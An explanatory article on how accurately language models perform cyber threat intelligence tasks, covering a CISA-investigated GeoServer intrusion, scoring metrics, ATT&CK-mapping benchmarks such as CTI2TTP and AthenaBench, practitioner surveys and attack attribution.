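# How reliable are language models as analysts of cyber threat intelligence?

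## What does a threat intelligence analyst do, and what is handed to a language model?

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use. Analysts at companies, government agencies and security vendors produce it so that the people who watch a network know what to look for and the people who maintain software know what to patch first. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) say in *A SoK for SoCs* that CTI is needed because attackers reuse the same methods against many targets, while each victim sees only the attack on itself. A victim that shares what it learned lets others spot the same attack sooner.

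Much of a threat intelligence analyst's job is reading and writing. Analysts read logs, malware reports, news articles and each other's research, and they write summaries, warnings and entries in standard catalogues. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do all of this to some degree, and security teams now give them parts of the work. The quality of the results has to be assessed separately for each part, because copying an IP address out of an article is a very different task from naming the government behind an attack.

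### From an alert to a published report

On 31 July 2024, a monitoring tool at a large US federal agency flagged a file on a database server as suspected malware. The alert went to the agency's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and investigates alerts. The team decides whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation, which is called alert triage. In this case, the SOC contained the server and asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for help. CISA published an account of the incident in September 2025.

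Investigators begin by collecting indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are concrete traces of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). CISA listed nine, two IP addresses and seven hashes, so that other organisations could search their own systems for them. Even this plain list needed judgement, as CISA warned that some of the addresses might also carry legitimate traffic and that defenders should investigate before blocking anything.

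Analysts also need to know how the attackers got in. They had entered on 11 July through a flaw in GeoServer, an open-source program for sharing map data. The flaw had been public for eleven days, and its CVE number, the public identifier for a known software vulnerability, was CVE-2024-36401. Analysts also want to know how severe such a flaw is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard formula for scoring severity from 0 to 10, based on a few judgements such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how complex the attack is. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) vulnerability in evaluating property name expressions in Geoserver* (2024), gives it 9.8, which counts as critical.

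A third catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names the kind of mistake that caused a vulnerability. Experts can disagree about which label applies. NIST's *CVE-2024-36401 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists both CWE-95 ("eval injection"), assigned by the code-hosting company GitHub, and the broader CWE-94 ("code injection"), assigned by NIST itself. Both labels are reasonable, but a model that picks one of them will be marked right or wrong depending on whose label is in the answer key.

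Then the analyst uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, to describe what the attackers did. ATT&CK groups numbered techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting in, staying in or stealing passwords. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques. For example, T1059 is Command and Scripting Interpreter, and T1059.001 is the same behaviour with Microsoft's PowerShell. CISA mapped the intrusion to 22 techniques and sub-techniques under ten tactics, and classed the break-in through GeoServer as T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

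There are many labels to choose from. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the current version of the catalogue for company networks, released in October 2026. CISA used a version three releases older, so anyone who reuses its labels has to check that they still apply. The boundaries between categories are not always clear either. CISA's narrative puts the attackers' abuse of a Windows file-transfer service under evading detection, while its summary table puts it under persistence.

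Readers of such a report usually want to know who carried out the attack. The person or group behind an attack is the threat actor, and analysts call a persistent and often state-backed group an APT, for "advanced persistent threat". Attribution is the judgement that a given threat actor carried out a given attack. CISA made no public attribution and referred only to "cyber threat actors", which is reasonable when the evidence is thin.

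Before publication, someone has to remove details that would expose the victim, such as staff names and internal machine names, while keeping the attacker's details. A victim's hostname, which must be removed, can look identical to an attacker's, which the report is meant to share. The analyst then puts the findings into the forms that recipients need. In Vasan and colleagues' worked example, one incident yields a public report for human readers and a file for trusted partners in STIX, a machine-readable format for sharing threat intelligence. That file is useful only if the partners' software can open it.

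### Working from other people's reports

CISA's investigators had evidence from the intrusion itself. Many analysts start instead from articles that other people have written. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in Microsoft's threat intelligence division, where an analyst typically spends several hours on a single incident.

The work has three stages. In triage, an analyst reviews articles collected by an automatic crawler, discards those with no useful information about a threat, and prioritizes the rest by subject and target. In deep search, the analyst follows links and runs queries to find further sources on the same incident, keeping those that add something. Drafting runs alongside the search. The analyst starts a report from the original article and adds IoCs, ATT&CK techniques, a timeline, mitigation advice, a profile of the threat actor and the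 root cause. The report is done when new searches find nothing more of substance.

Microsoft uses language models in all of these stages. In its system, a model writes the search queries, filters the links and drafts a report with citations. Human experts then correct the draft, and the system checks technical details against outside databases such as VirusTotal, a service that collects information on malicious files. Chen and colleagues concluded from their own tests of models working alone that both kinds of check are necessary.

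A model's task is much harder when it starts from raw evidence such as logs than when it starts from an article. The article's writer has already decided which of thousands of log entries matter, and often describes the attacker's behaviour in words close to ATT&CK's own. Most research has been on the easier task. Of the 123 papers on threat intelligence that Vasan and colleagues reviewed, 71 deal with using intelligence that someone has already shared, and only 16 with producing it from an organisation's own evidence or with sharing it.

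### Counting right answers

Suppose a report describes five ATT&CK techniques. A model reads it and names six, of which three are right. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, so here it is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found: 3 out of 5, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

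F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.55

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by listing everything. Suppose a model answers every question with all 706 techniques and sub-techniques in the catalogue. It finds all five right answers, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 0.7%. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, almost as good as the score of the model that selects its answers, while the harmonic mean, F1, is 1.4%.

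Evaluators also have to decide which answers count as correct. If the attackers used PowerShell and the model answers T1059 instead of T1059.001, a lenient examiner would accept the answer but a strict one would not. Two studies with different rules can therefore report very different scores for the same answers.

These numbers measure some kinds of failure better than others. The failure that gets the most attention is hallucination, a statement that neither the source material nor the facts support. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an article contained a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a programmer's code. The model reported it as the hash of a malicious file, which looks similar. A defender who trusted the answer would have searched for a file that had no part in the attack.

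Omission, where the model leaves out a relevant fact, is harder to notice because everything it does write may be true. Asked about a group called WIRTE, a model produced one short line on its links to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang. The human experts expected much more, including how long the group has been active, whom it targets and how it gains access to their systems. Models also apply wrong labels. One correctly gave the number T1556.004 for an observed behaviour but attached the name of a different technique, so a reader can't tell which of the two is right.

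A model is inconsistent if it gives different answers to the same evidence on different occasions. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Chen and colleagues reduced this almost to zero for their tests, but an analyst using an ordinary chat window usually cannot. A model's confidence can also be misplaced. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so of a hundred attributions it makes with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. If only fifty are, the stated confidence is harmful because it leads the analyst to skip checks that are needed.

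### Why a miss usually costs more

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but defenders rarely do. In the case that CISA investigated, the breached agency's monitoring tool detected one of the attackers' programs on the GeoServer machine on 15 July, but nobody saw the alert. In the sixteen days before the alert of 31 July, the attackers scanned the agency's network extensively and broke into a second GeoServer. If the first of these alerts had been a false alarm, checking it would have taken an analyst only a short investigation.

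False alarms still do harm, because they arrive in large numbers and a team overwhelmed by them will overlook real ones. If a shared report contains a false indicator, every recipient who loads it into their own tools gets the false alarms too. The trade-off therefore depends on the volume of alarms and on who has to deal with the mistakes. But people can see a false alarm and complain about it, whereas they won't notice a missed attack until the damage shows.

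*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 45% of the security practitioners surveyed judge their AI tools by the time and money saved and 37% track precision, but only 25% track recall, the share of real attacks that a tool catches. A tool could halve the workload while dropping a tenth of the real attacks unnoticed, and still look successful by the most common measure.

### How many teams use models

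The same survey is the most quoted source on how common AI has become in security work. SANS, a company that trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners worldwide. Bromiley reports that 78% actively use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. "AI" here also covers tools such as anomaly detectors, which need not involve a language model, so 78% is not the share who use language models. On generative AI, 41% said that their organisation uses it for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% said that people use it informally with no policy. The most common tasks were analysing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%), with incident reports at 40%.

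These figures are probably higher than they would be for the industry as a whole. Every respondent worked for an organisation that already used AI or planned to, and the sponsors that the SANS Institute (2026) lists, including Google, Microsoft and Fortinet, sell security products. The use is also often shallow, since only 27% of those using AI called their deployment mature.

Some 63% of practitioners in the survey reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, compared with 45% in 2025. About two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said that it had happened more than twenty times. These figures are not error rates, because the survey has no count of the questions teams asked. Twenty misleading answers would be disastrous in fifty questions but excellent in fifty thousand. The rise since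 2025 is also ambiguous, because it may reflect heavier use. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor whose comment Bromiley includes, thinks that the tools have not become worse and that teams now use them enough to notice their flaws.

A much smaller survey seems to show the opposite. Vasan and colleagues questioned 18 practitioners at five organisations, all of whom routinely produce and share threat intelligence. Only three used language models for this work. Fifteen used scripts that they or their colleagues had written, and 13 worked by hand (they could choose more than one answer).

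The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The SANS figure covers AI of any kind, anywhere in an organisation's security strategy. Vasan and colleagues asked each person for their main approach to one specific step, analysing logs to generate intelligence. An analyst who runs a Python script over the logs and then asks a chatbot to tidy up the report would be counted in the 78% but not among the three. The 18 people, from five organisations, are too few to estimate a rate for the profession, but their answers show that specialists with dedicated teams still do this step largely without language models.

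Another SANS survey's figure falls in between, as one would expect from its question. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of organisations use AI in their threat intelligence programmes, mainly to summarise data and write reports, with a human still checking. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have a defined place for it in their workflow.

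The 18 practitioners would like to hand over more work to AI than they do. Fifteen saw filtering noisy logs as a good use of AI, but 16, when asked about their concerns, doubted that it could do this reliably. At least 13 must therefore have given both answers.

### The tests are older than the tools

Published tests lag behind the models that people use. Many studies from 2025 and 2026 tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, or GPT-5, released in August 2025. CyberThreat-Eval, published in March 2026, reports results for GPT-4o and o3-mini. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on this scale and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, and stronger models have come out since.

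Evaluations of outdated models are a problem across the whole field of AI testing. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations, many of them medical, and measured how old the newest model in each was at publication. The median age more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell modestly in 2026. Of the 2026 evaluations whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% were published after that successor's release. Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Among the journal articles that were published after a successor's release and had usable dates, about four in five reached the journal when the successor was already out.

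Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the gap in ability instead of age. The median paper in their collection tested a model 10.45 points on Epoch's scale below the best one then available, about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. However, they had to estimate many of the test dates, and the gap was only 3.52 points in the papers that stated the date.

A low score for GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about what an analyst would get from a current model. But some old weaknesses remain, and only new tests can show which ones. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". When Vasan and colleagues gave raw evidence to much newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2), the models still recovered only a fraction of the indicators in it.

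## How accurately do models map reported incidents to ATT&CK?

To map a report to ATT&CK, an analyst reads what the attackers did and names the matching techniques in the catalogue. In an example sentence from *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), a macro, which is a small program inside an office document, drops a script onto the victim's computer. The script starts PowerShell, which downloads another module. The correct techniques are Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) for the script and PowerShell, and Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) for the download. The sentence uses neither name, and the analyst has to find both among 211 techniques.

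Models' measured accuracy at mapping incidents to ATT&CK depends heavily on the test. The best model in Ryan and colleagues' main comparison reached an F1 of 0.22, while another study reports 0.87. On a third test, GPT-5 identifies the right technique 76% of the time. Some of the spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from what the models had to read and how the researchers counted the answers.

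### Seven open-weight models on real reports

Ryan and colleagues collected 83 reports from The DFIR Report, a site that publishes detailed accounts of real intrusions, and split them into 2,076 sentences. Where a report had a case summary, which describes the attack in ordinary prose, they used only that part. Two of the researchers labelled the sentences with ATT&CK techniques, ignoring sub-techniques. They found at least one technique in 1,281 sentences and none in the other 795. Of the sentences with a technique, 515 have two or more, up to a maximum of nine. Ten techniques account for about half of the 2,028 labels, while 27 appear only once.

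The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Organisations that don't want to send confidential incident reports to an outside company often prefer such models. The smallest was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest was DeepSeek-V2.5, with 236 billion. Every prompt included the full list of 211 techniques, so the models didn't need to have memorised it.

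DeepSeek-V2.5 did best, with a micro F1 of 0.22. Micro F1 pools the answers to all sentences before calculating precision and recall, so common techniques count most. The model's precision was 0.21 and its recall 0.23, so it found roughly 470 of the 2,028 labels and gave about 1,750 wrong answers. An analyst would have to redo the work. No model scored above 0.15 on macro F1, which averages the separate scores for each technique and so gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones.

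Larger models generally did better. Average scores rose from 0.09 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.20 for DeepSeek-V2.5, and the rank correlation between size and F1 was 0.85, although seven models is a small sample. The one big exception was OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, which averaged 0.02 because it named almost nothing and never found more than 4% of the techniques. Ryan and colleagues point to its architecture or training, but the score is so low that a technical problem with the set-up is also possible. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, by contrast, named so many techniques that about nine in ten were wrong.

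Changes to the prompt made little difference. The average F1 was 0.13 without either change, 0.15 with three worked examples, and 0.14 when the models were asked to reason step by step. Neither improvement was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.02 to 0.05 for DeepSeek-V2.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but nothing useful for the other five models.

Retrieval-augmented generation helped more. In this method, a program finds the five technique definitions closest to the sentence and adds them to the prompt. With retrieval, the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.32 and its recall rose to 0.41, but nearly three-quarters of its answers were still wrong. Ryan and colleagues compare the 0.32 with DeepSeek's 0.22, though they acknowledge that the models and prompts also differed. The switch of model can't explain the gain, because the same Llama never scored above 0.21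 without retrieval in any configuration that ran. Macro F1 nearly doubled to 0.28, which suggests that the definitions help most with rare techniques.

The models also appear to have judged each sentence in isolation. The prompt, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, included a role, the list of techniques, instructions and, in some runs, examples, but no neighbouring sentences. The human annotators worked report by report. For example, one sentence states only that the researchers are highly confident that delivery was by email. The answer key labels it Phishing, which makes sense to someone who has read the rest of the case. GPT-OSS 20B answered that there was no technique, which is defensible based on that sentence alone.

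Other errors are harder to excuse. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters answered Data Staged for a statement that the attackers had "staged" ransomware on each machine, but that technique is about gathering stolen data before sending it out. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered Hijack Execution Flow for a comment that one step was probably meant to evade detection of command-line execution. The sentence contained no technique, and the model apparently chose that answer because of the word "execution".

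### How far experts agree

A model's score also depends on the quality of the answer key. Ryan and colleagues measured the agreement between their two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement is important because most techniques are absent from most sentences. Suppose two experts each read the same 100 sentences and assign T1059 to ten of them, with seven in common. They agree on those seven and on the 87 sentences that neither labelled, so their observed agreement is 94%. But two people who each assigned ten labels at random would agree on 82% of the sentences on average. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

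Ryan and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.68, close to this example, with 65 of the 114 techniques reaching 0.7. Researchers conventionally call this "substantial" agreement. If one of the two experts in the example were scored against the other's labels, that expert would get seven of ten labels right and find seven of the ten correct ones, for an F1 of 0.70. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target for a model. A gap of a few points between two models near 0.7 may only reflect which expert's labeling habits each model happens to share. But a score of 0.22 is far too low for human disagreement to explain.

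The figure of 0.68 is uncertain. The researchers checked agreement on samples, first of 195 sentences and later of 98 that they had relabelled. Such samples provide almost no evidence about the 27 techniques that occur only once in the collection.

Human annotators agree more on some collections of reports than on others. In *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled each of 150 reports, with a kappa of 0.76 and an F1 of 81% when one expert was scored against the other. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an F1 of only 54% between two annotators' lists of techniques for the same documents in AnnoCTR, a widely used set of labelled reports. It also cites a study by Virkud and colleagues of detection tools from three major vendors. The tools' technique labels did not overlap at all on 51% of the malicious items they had in common.

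Many of these disagreements come from the catalogue and the reports rather than from careless annotators. Meng and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which an adversary acquired administrator credentials from a server. One expert might choose OS Credential Dumping (T1003), assuming that the attacker extracted them from memory. Another might choose Unsecured Credentials (T1552), assuming that they were stored unprotected in a file. The sentence doesn't contain enough detail to decide between the two. Cheng and colleagues' annotators also disagreed when a sentence described two actions at once, mentioned only the effect of a technique, or made the attacker's goal clear but not the method.

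Some labels are wrong. Cheng and colleagues reviewed part of TRAM, another popular collection, and found techniques attached to sentences of general background. They also found unlabeled sentences that described a technique in unusual words. A model that reads such a sentence correctly is marked wrong.

A system trained on one set of labels can learn the habits of the people who made them. Meng and colleagues trained a tool called TTPXHunter on the examples that MITRE publishes with ATT&CK. It had a macro F1 of 0.88 on further examples from the same source, but its score fell to 0.31 on sentences from real reports that experts had labelled. A high score in a tool's own paper is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on new reports.

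### Why GPT-5 scores 76% on another test

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on matching 500 short attack scenarios to ATT&amp;CK techniques, with one correct technique for each scenario. GPT-5 got 76.0% right, and 79.6% with web search. GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios, which Alam and colleagues concede may give it a modest advantage. The advantage is probably small, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.2%.

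Each scenario in Ryan and colleagues' test has exactly one answer, while a real sentence may have none or several, but this difference matters less than it might seem. A model that gave exactly one technique for each of the 2,076 real sentences, and was right whenever a right answer existed, would raise 795 false alarms and miss every additional technique. Its precision would be 62%, its recall 63% and its F1 0.62. A model has to choose the wrong technique most of the time to get an F1 of 0.22.

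The text makes a bigger difference. GPT-5 wrote each scenario from ATT&CK's description of a single technique, so the details all tend to indicate that technique. In one scenario, an attacker stops a server's security software, changes its settings so that it won't restart properly, exempts a folder from scanning and turns off event logging, which are all examples of Impair Defenses (T1562). By contrast, sentences in Ryan and colleagues' collection average 18 words and may contain a single ambiguous clue.

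The models were also very different. Alam and colleagues tested GPT-5, which was one of the best models available at the time. Ryan and colleagues tested open models compressed to 4-bit precision, which stores each parameter in far less memory than usual. Compression can make a model's answers worse, but Ryan and colleagues did not run the uncompressed versions, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

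Two comparisons help separate the effect of the text from that of the model. The smallest Llama did badly on both tests. Meng and colleagues tested a newer frontier model, GPT-5.2, on sentences from real reports, with no extra help.

| What the models read | Model | Score (0 to 1) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenarios (Alam and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | Accuracy |
| Generated scenarios | Llama 3 70B | 0.32 | Accuracy |
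| Generated scenarios | GPT-5 | 0.76 | Accuracy |
| Sentences from incident reports (Ryan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 0.11 | Best micro F1 |
| Sentences from incident reports | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | 0.21 | Best micro F1 |
| Expert-labelled report sentences (Meng and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | Macro F1 |
| Expert-labelled report sentences | GPT-5.2 | 0.35 | Macro F1 |

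The measures differ, so only large gaps between scores mean much. Macro F1 tends to be lower than accuracy. On the same sentences, for example, TTPXHunter had an accuracy of 0.45 and a macro F1 of 0.31. Still, the results show fairly clearly that small models do poorly on any text, while frontier models do well on tidy scenarios but much worse on real sentences, so better models close only part of the gap. Even on MITRE's own short examples, the best score that Meng and colleagues report for a general model without extra help is 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

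### The USENIX review of older and newer methods

Researchers tried to automate this task long before ChatGPT. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025), a review for the USENIX Security conference, found 40 relevant works and sorted them into three approaches. Rule-based systems look for indicative words and phrases, classifiers learn from labelled sentences, and generative language models write an answer. The published scores were not comparable because almost every group had used its own data and selection of ATT&amp;CK techniques. The reviewers therefore rebuilt the 16 basic methods behind these systems and ran them on the same two datasets, AnnoCTR and a version of TRAM.

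Ryan and colleagues report that the review's best F1 scores were 0.71 on TRAM and 0.63 on AnnoCTR, both from classifiers. Büchel and colleagues describe a performance limit that no existing approach seems to exceed.

Classifiers and language models did best when developers knew in advance which techniques could appear. The reviewers call this a closed set, and most papers use one. The old rule-based systems beat both in an open set, where any ATT&CK technique may appear and nobody can tune the system to the test data. All the approaches got worse as the number of possible techniques grew.

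This doesn't show that word-matching beats today's language models, because the review's generative model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same small model that scored 16% on the generated scenarios where GPT-5 scored 76%. Büchel and colleagues warn readers to look at relative differences, especially within each approach, rather than absolute values. The rule-based result is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues ran TTPDrill, a well-known rule-based tool, on their 150 reports and measured an F1 of 7%.

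The review's point about ambiguous techniques should hold for any model. Suppose an attacker changes the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, so that malware starts whenever a user logs on. ATT&CK has a sub-technique for this kind of automatic start (T1547.001) and a separate technique for modifying the registry (T1112). Predicting which one an analyst would choose requires knowing why the attacker made the change, which is often unclear from a single sentence. The reviewers concluded that current approaches are not reliable enough for fully automatic use. They recommended using a rule-based system with high recall to assist analysts, and thought better labelled data would help more than another model.

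### Several reports on one campaign

Well-known attacks usually generate many reports, each covering a different part of the story. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, tested whether combining them helps. They took 90 reports on three incidents involving widely used software (SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils), leaving out any that printed ATT&CK numbers because a method could simply copy them. They then ran 29 methods from the USENIX review on each report separately and merged the techniques each method found for the same incident.

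The median F1 of the eight methods based on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 47.7% on single reports to 60.1%, mostly because of higher recall. The rule-based methods improved from 56.8% to 65.2%, while the 15 classifiers fell from 59.3% to 41.5%.

The comparison between single-report and combined scores is flawed because the texts and the correct answers changed along with the number of reports. The single-report scores come from the review's two collections, and the combined scores come from reports on the three campaigns. The classifiers may have scored lower on the combined reports mainly because they had trained on a different kind of text.

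Better evidence comes from adding reports on the same campaign one at a time. Recall climbed steeply over the first 5 to 10 reports, and F1 usually levelled off after 5 to 13. But Haque and colleagues used the answer key to identify the most useful reports and added those first, so an analyst without the key will probably need more. The reports that contributed most were generally longer, which makes length a useful guide when choosing, and many came from government agencies such as CISA or from large vendors. Readability made no consistent difference.

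Combining reports did not solve the problem. The best F1 was 78.6% for SolarWinds and only 54.9% for XZ Utils. Some of the remaining errors confused similar techniques, such as Develop Capabilities (T1587) and Obtain Capabilities (T1588), which differ in whether the attackers built their tools or acquired them. Across all three campaigns, 13 of 65 wrong answers, or one in five, were close in meaning to a correct one. Haque and colleagues say up to a third were, which is the share for SolarWinds (5 of 15). In 38 of the 65 cases, the wrong technique served the same tactic as the nearest correct one.

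### Checking each technique against the text

Cheng and colleagues' system, CTI2TTP, has the highest scores on real reports. A language model first breaks a report down into single actions, such as copying an administrator's permissions to a guest account. An ordinary program then finds the passage of up to five sentences that best matches each action. Next, the language model proposes five techniques for the action. It compares each technique with the passage and with MITRE's official definition, then rates from 0 to 1 how well the passage supports it. The system keeps techniques rated at least 0.7.

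Cheng and colleagues tested CTI2TTP on 150 complete reports from 12 security vendors and news sites. With GPT-4o as its language model, CTI2TTP reached a precision of 82%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 87%. When GPT-4o read the reports and reasoned step by step without CTI2TTP, its F1 was 58%. The difference was largest for rare techniques, which appear in fewer than five reports. On these, CTI2TTP had an F1 of 73%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o without it.

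GPT-4o scored 59% when it wrote questions about its own answer, answered them from the whole report and then revised, about the same as with no checking. CTI2TTP uses a narrower check, in which the model compares one action with one passage and one definition. Removing this final check lowered precision from 82% to 56%. Removing the first step, so that the system worked from the undivided report, lowered recall from 96% to 76%. The check also rejected 24 correct answers across the 150 reports.

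The 87% is probably too optimistic for other set-ups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-4o, the system's F1 was 71%, only six points better than the same model with a plain prompt. The system also scored 71% with DeepSeek v3.2. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 62%, below the 68% from plain prompting. Gemini accepted too much in the final check, and a stricter threshold of 0.85 raised the score to 71%. The prompts and threshold seem to suit GPT-4o especially well. A team using the method with another model should expect an F1 nearer 70% and should set the threshold on its own reports.

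These scores are far higher than Ryan and colleagues' partly because the models read complete reports instead of single sentences. A complete report gives a model more context, and the model needs to find each technique only once, even if the report mentions it in ten places. Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference in their own tests, where GPT-4o with the plain step-by-step prompt scored 58% on complete reports but 13% on the part of TRAM that they had corrected, which consists of separate sentences. The two collections differ in other respects, so context doesn't explain the whole gap. Small models may not benefit from longer text. In the USENIX review, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with retrieval did worse on whole documents than on single sentences.

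### What a wrong or missing technique costs

Defenders use these mappings to write detection rules, profile threat actors and decide which protections to pay for. If a mapping leaves out a technique, defenders may never write a rule to detect it.

Haque and colleagues tested how mapping errors would affect a defender's choice of security controls. They linked each technique to the controls that protect against it, using a framework of 73 controls for software supply chains, and compared the controls selected from the model's mapping with those selected from the correct one. The method with the best overall coverage, a prompt with retrieval, missed 8 of 35 necessary controls for SolarWinds, 8 of 32 for XZ Utils and 11 of 38 for Log4j. All 29 methods missed certain controls in every campaign, including one for monitoring intrusions and one for managing suppliers.

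The researchers summarise this as missing about 10% of techniques and leaving about 23% of controls uncovered. The 23% is the SolarWinds result, but the 10% is harder to trace, because their own charts show the language model's recall for SolarWinds levelling off at about 75%. This measure of coverage also doesn't penalise a method for recommending unnecessary controls, so a model can improve its result by naming more techniques. The counts of missed controls are solid evidence that missed techniques lead to gaps in defences, but the evidence that the proportion missed grows between techniques and controls is weaker.

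A wrong technique can waste a defender's effort. Gemma answered Data Staged for ransomware that attackers had placed on each machine. A defender who trusted that answer would have searched for collections of stolen files instead of asking how the ransomware got there. Cheng and colleagues point out that one invented technique in a threat-hunting plan can waste hours of analysts' time. Other errors matter less. If a model confuses developing a tool with obtaining one, the defender's next steps may hardly change, yet F1 counts both kinds of error the same.

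A system like CTI2TTP lets users trade missed techniques against wrong answers by adjusting a threshold. With GPT-4o and a threshold of about 0.5 or lower, it found more than 98% of the techniques, but roughly a third of its answers were wrong, so this setting suits an analyst who will check every entry. Above 0.75, more than 90% of its answers were right and it still found over three-quarters of the techniques, which suits a tool that acts on the mapping automatically. Processing a report takes about a minute and a half and costs 23 cents, some 20 times as much as a plain prompt but far less than an hour of an analyst's time. Each answer comes with the supporting passage, so the analyst can check it without rereading the whole report.

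## Can models tell who carried out an attack?

The techniques in an ATT&CK mapping are also a clue to who carried out the attack. Analysts need much more evidence than this to attribute an attack, and some of that evidence will be incomplete, common to several groups or deliberately misleading. When GPT-5 read anonymised summaries of real attacks in AthenaBench, it named the right group in 39% of cases. With web search it reached 63%, but that figure probably overstates how well it would do on a new attack, because a search can find the published report the question is based on.

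### What analysts base an attribution on

Saha, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, interviewed 15 security practitioners, all with at least five years' experience, about how they attribute attacks. They first decide whether an incident is the work of an APT or of ordinary criminals. If it looks like an APT, they compare its techniques with those of known groups. The last step, which they often skip, is to try to establish which country or organisation was responsible. Seven of the 15 said victims care first about the full extent of the break-in, and one said the culprit's identity comes "right at the end, if at all".

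Defenders sometimes need to know who the attackers are while an attack is still under way. One practitioner imagined defending a Ukrainian network with intruders already moving through it. Russian attackers would probably try to destroy the network, while Chinese attackers might stay hidden for longer, so the defenders should stop the Russians first.

Twelve of the practitioners use evidence from the attackers' infrastructure, such as IP addresses, domain names and the servers that control the malware. Seven look at wording, including the attackers' choice of passwords and the comments in their code. Seven look for tools from earlier attacks, since custom malware that only one group has is a strong clue. Four consider working hours, and one of them noticed North Korean operators working from nine to nine, six days a week. The choice of targets also helps, since intruders who try to reach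 a shop's payment terminals reveal part of their goal even if they fail.

Much of the evidence is private. In the study by Saha and colleagues, thirteen practitioners compare a new incident with records of earlier ones, often from their own organisation's files. Seven exchange details in closed, trusted circles, and one runs such a group with about 150 analysts. A language model that has only read public reports has none of this information. The counts show what came up in open conversation, and Saha and colleagues warn against treating them as rates for the profession.

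Almost every clue has an innocent or alternative explanation, so analysts combine several and grade their confidence in the resulting judgement, usually as low, moderate or high. Readers use the grade to decide what they can safely do with the judgement. One practitioner's team takes an incident more seriously if it has even low confidence that an APT is targeting the organisation. Publicly blaming a government requires much higher confidence, because a mistake could cause a diplomatic or legal dispute.

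### Rival names and misleading clues

Security vendors name groups independently, so the same Russian state-sponsored group appears as APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium depending on the vendor. Thirteen of the 15 practitioners complained about inconsistent names. Because each vendor sees different victims, two names may also cover activity that only partly overlaps, and an analyst who treats them as synonyms can merge two groups.

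Vendors often use different names for the same group, which makes it harder for a model to find the right reports. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as CTIArena, tested ten models on nine threat intelligence tasks. Its "entity attribution" tasks match text to ATT&CK and CWE entries, so they don't test whether a model can tell who carried out an attack. The closest task is to profile a known group by combining reports from different vendors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 with an ordinary text search and 0.64 with a search that treated a group's various names as one. The second search also ignored clutter such as advertisements and menus, so the names don't account for the whole gain. The smallest Llama did worse with it, falling from 0.46 to 0.42.

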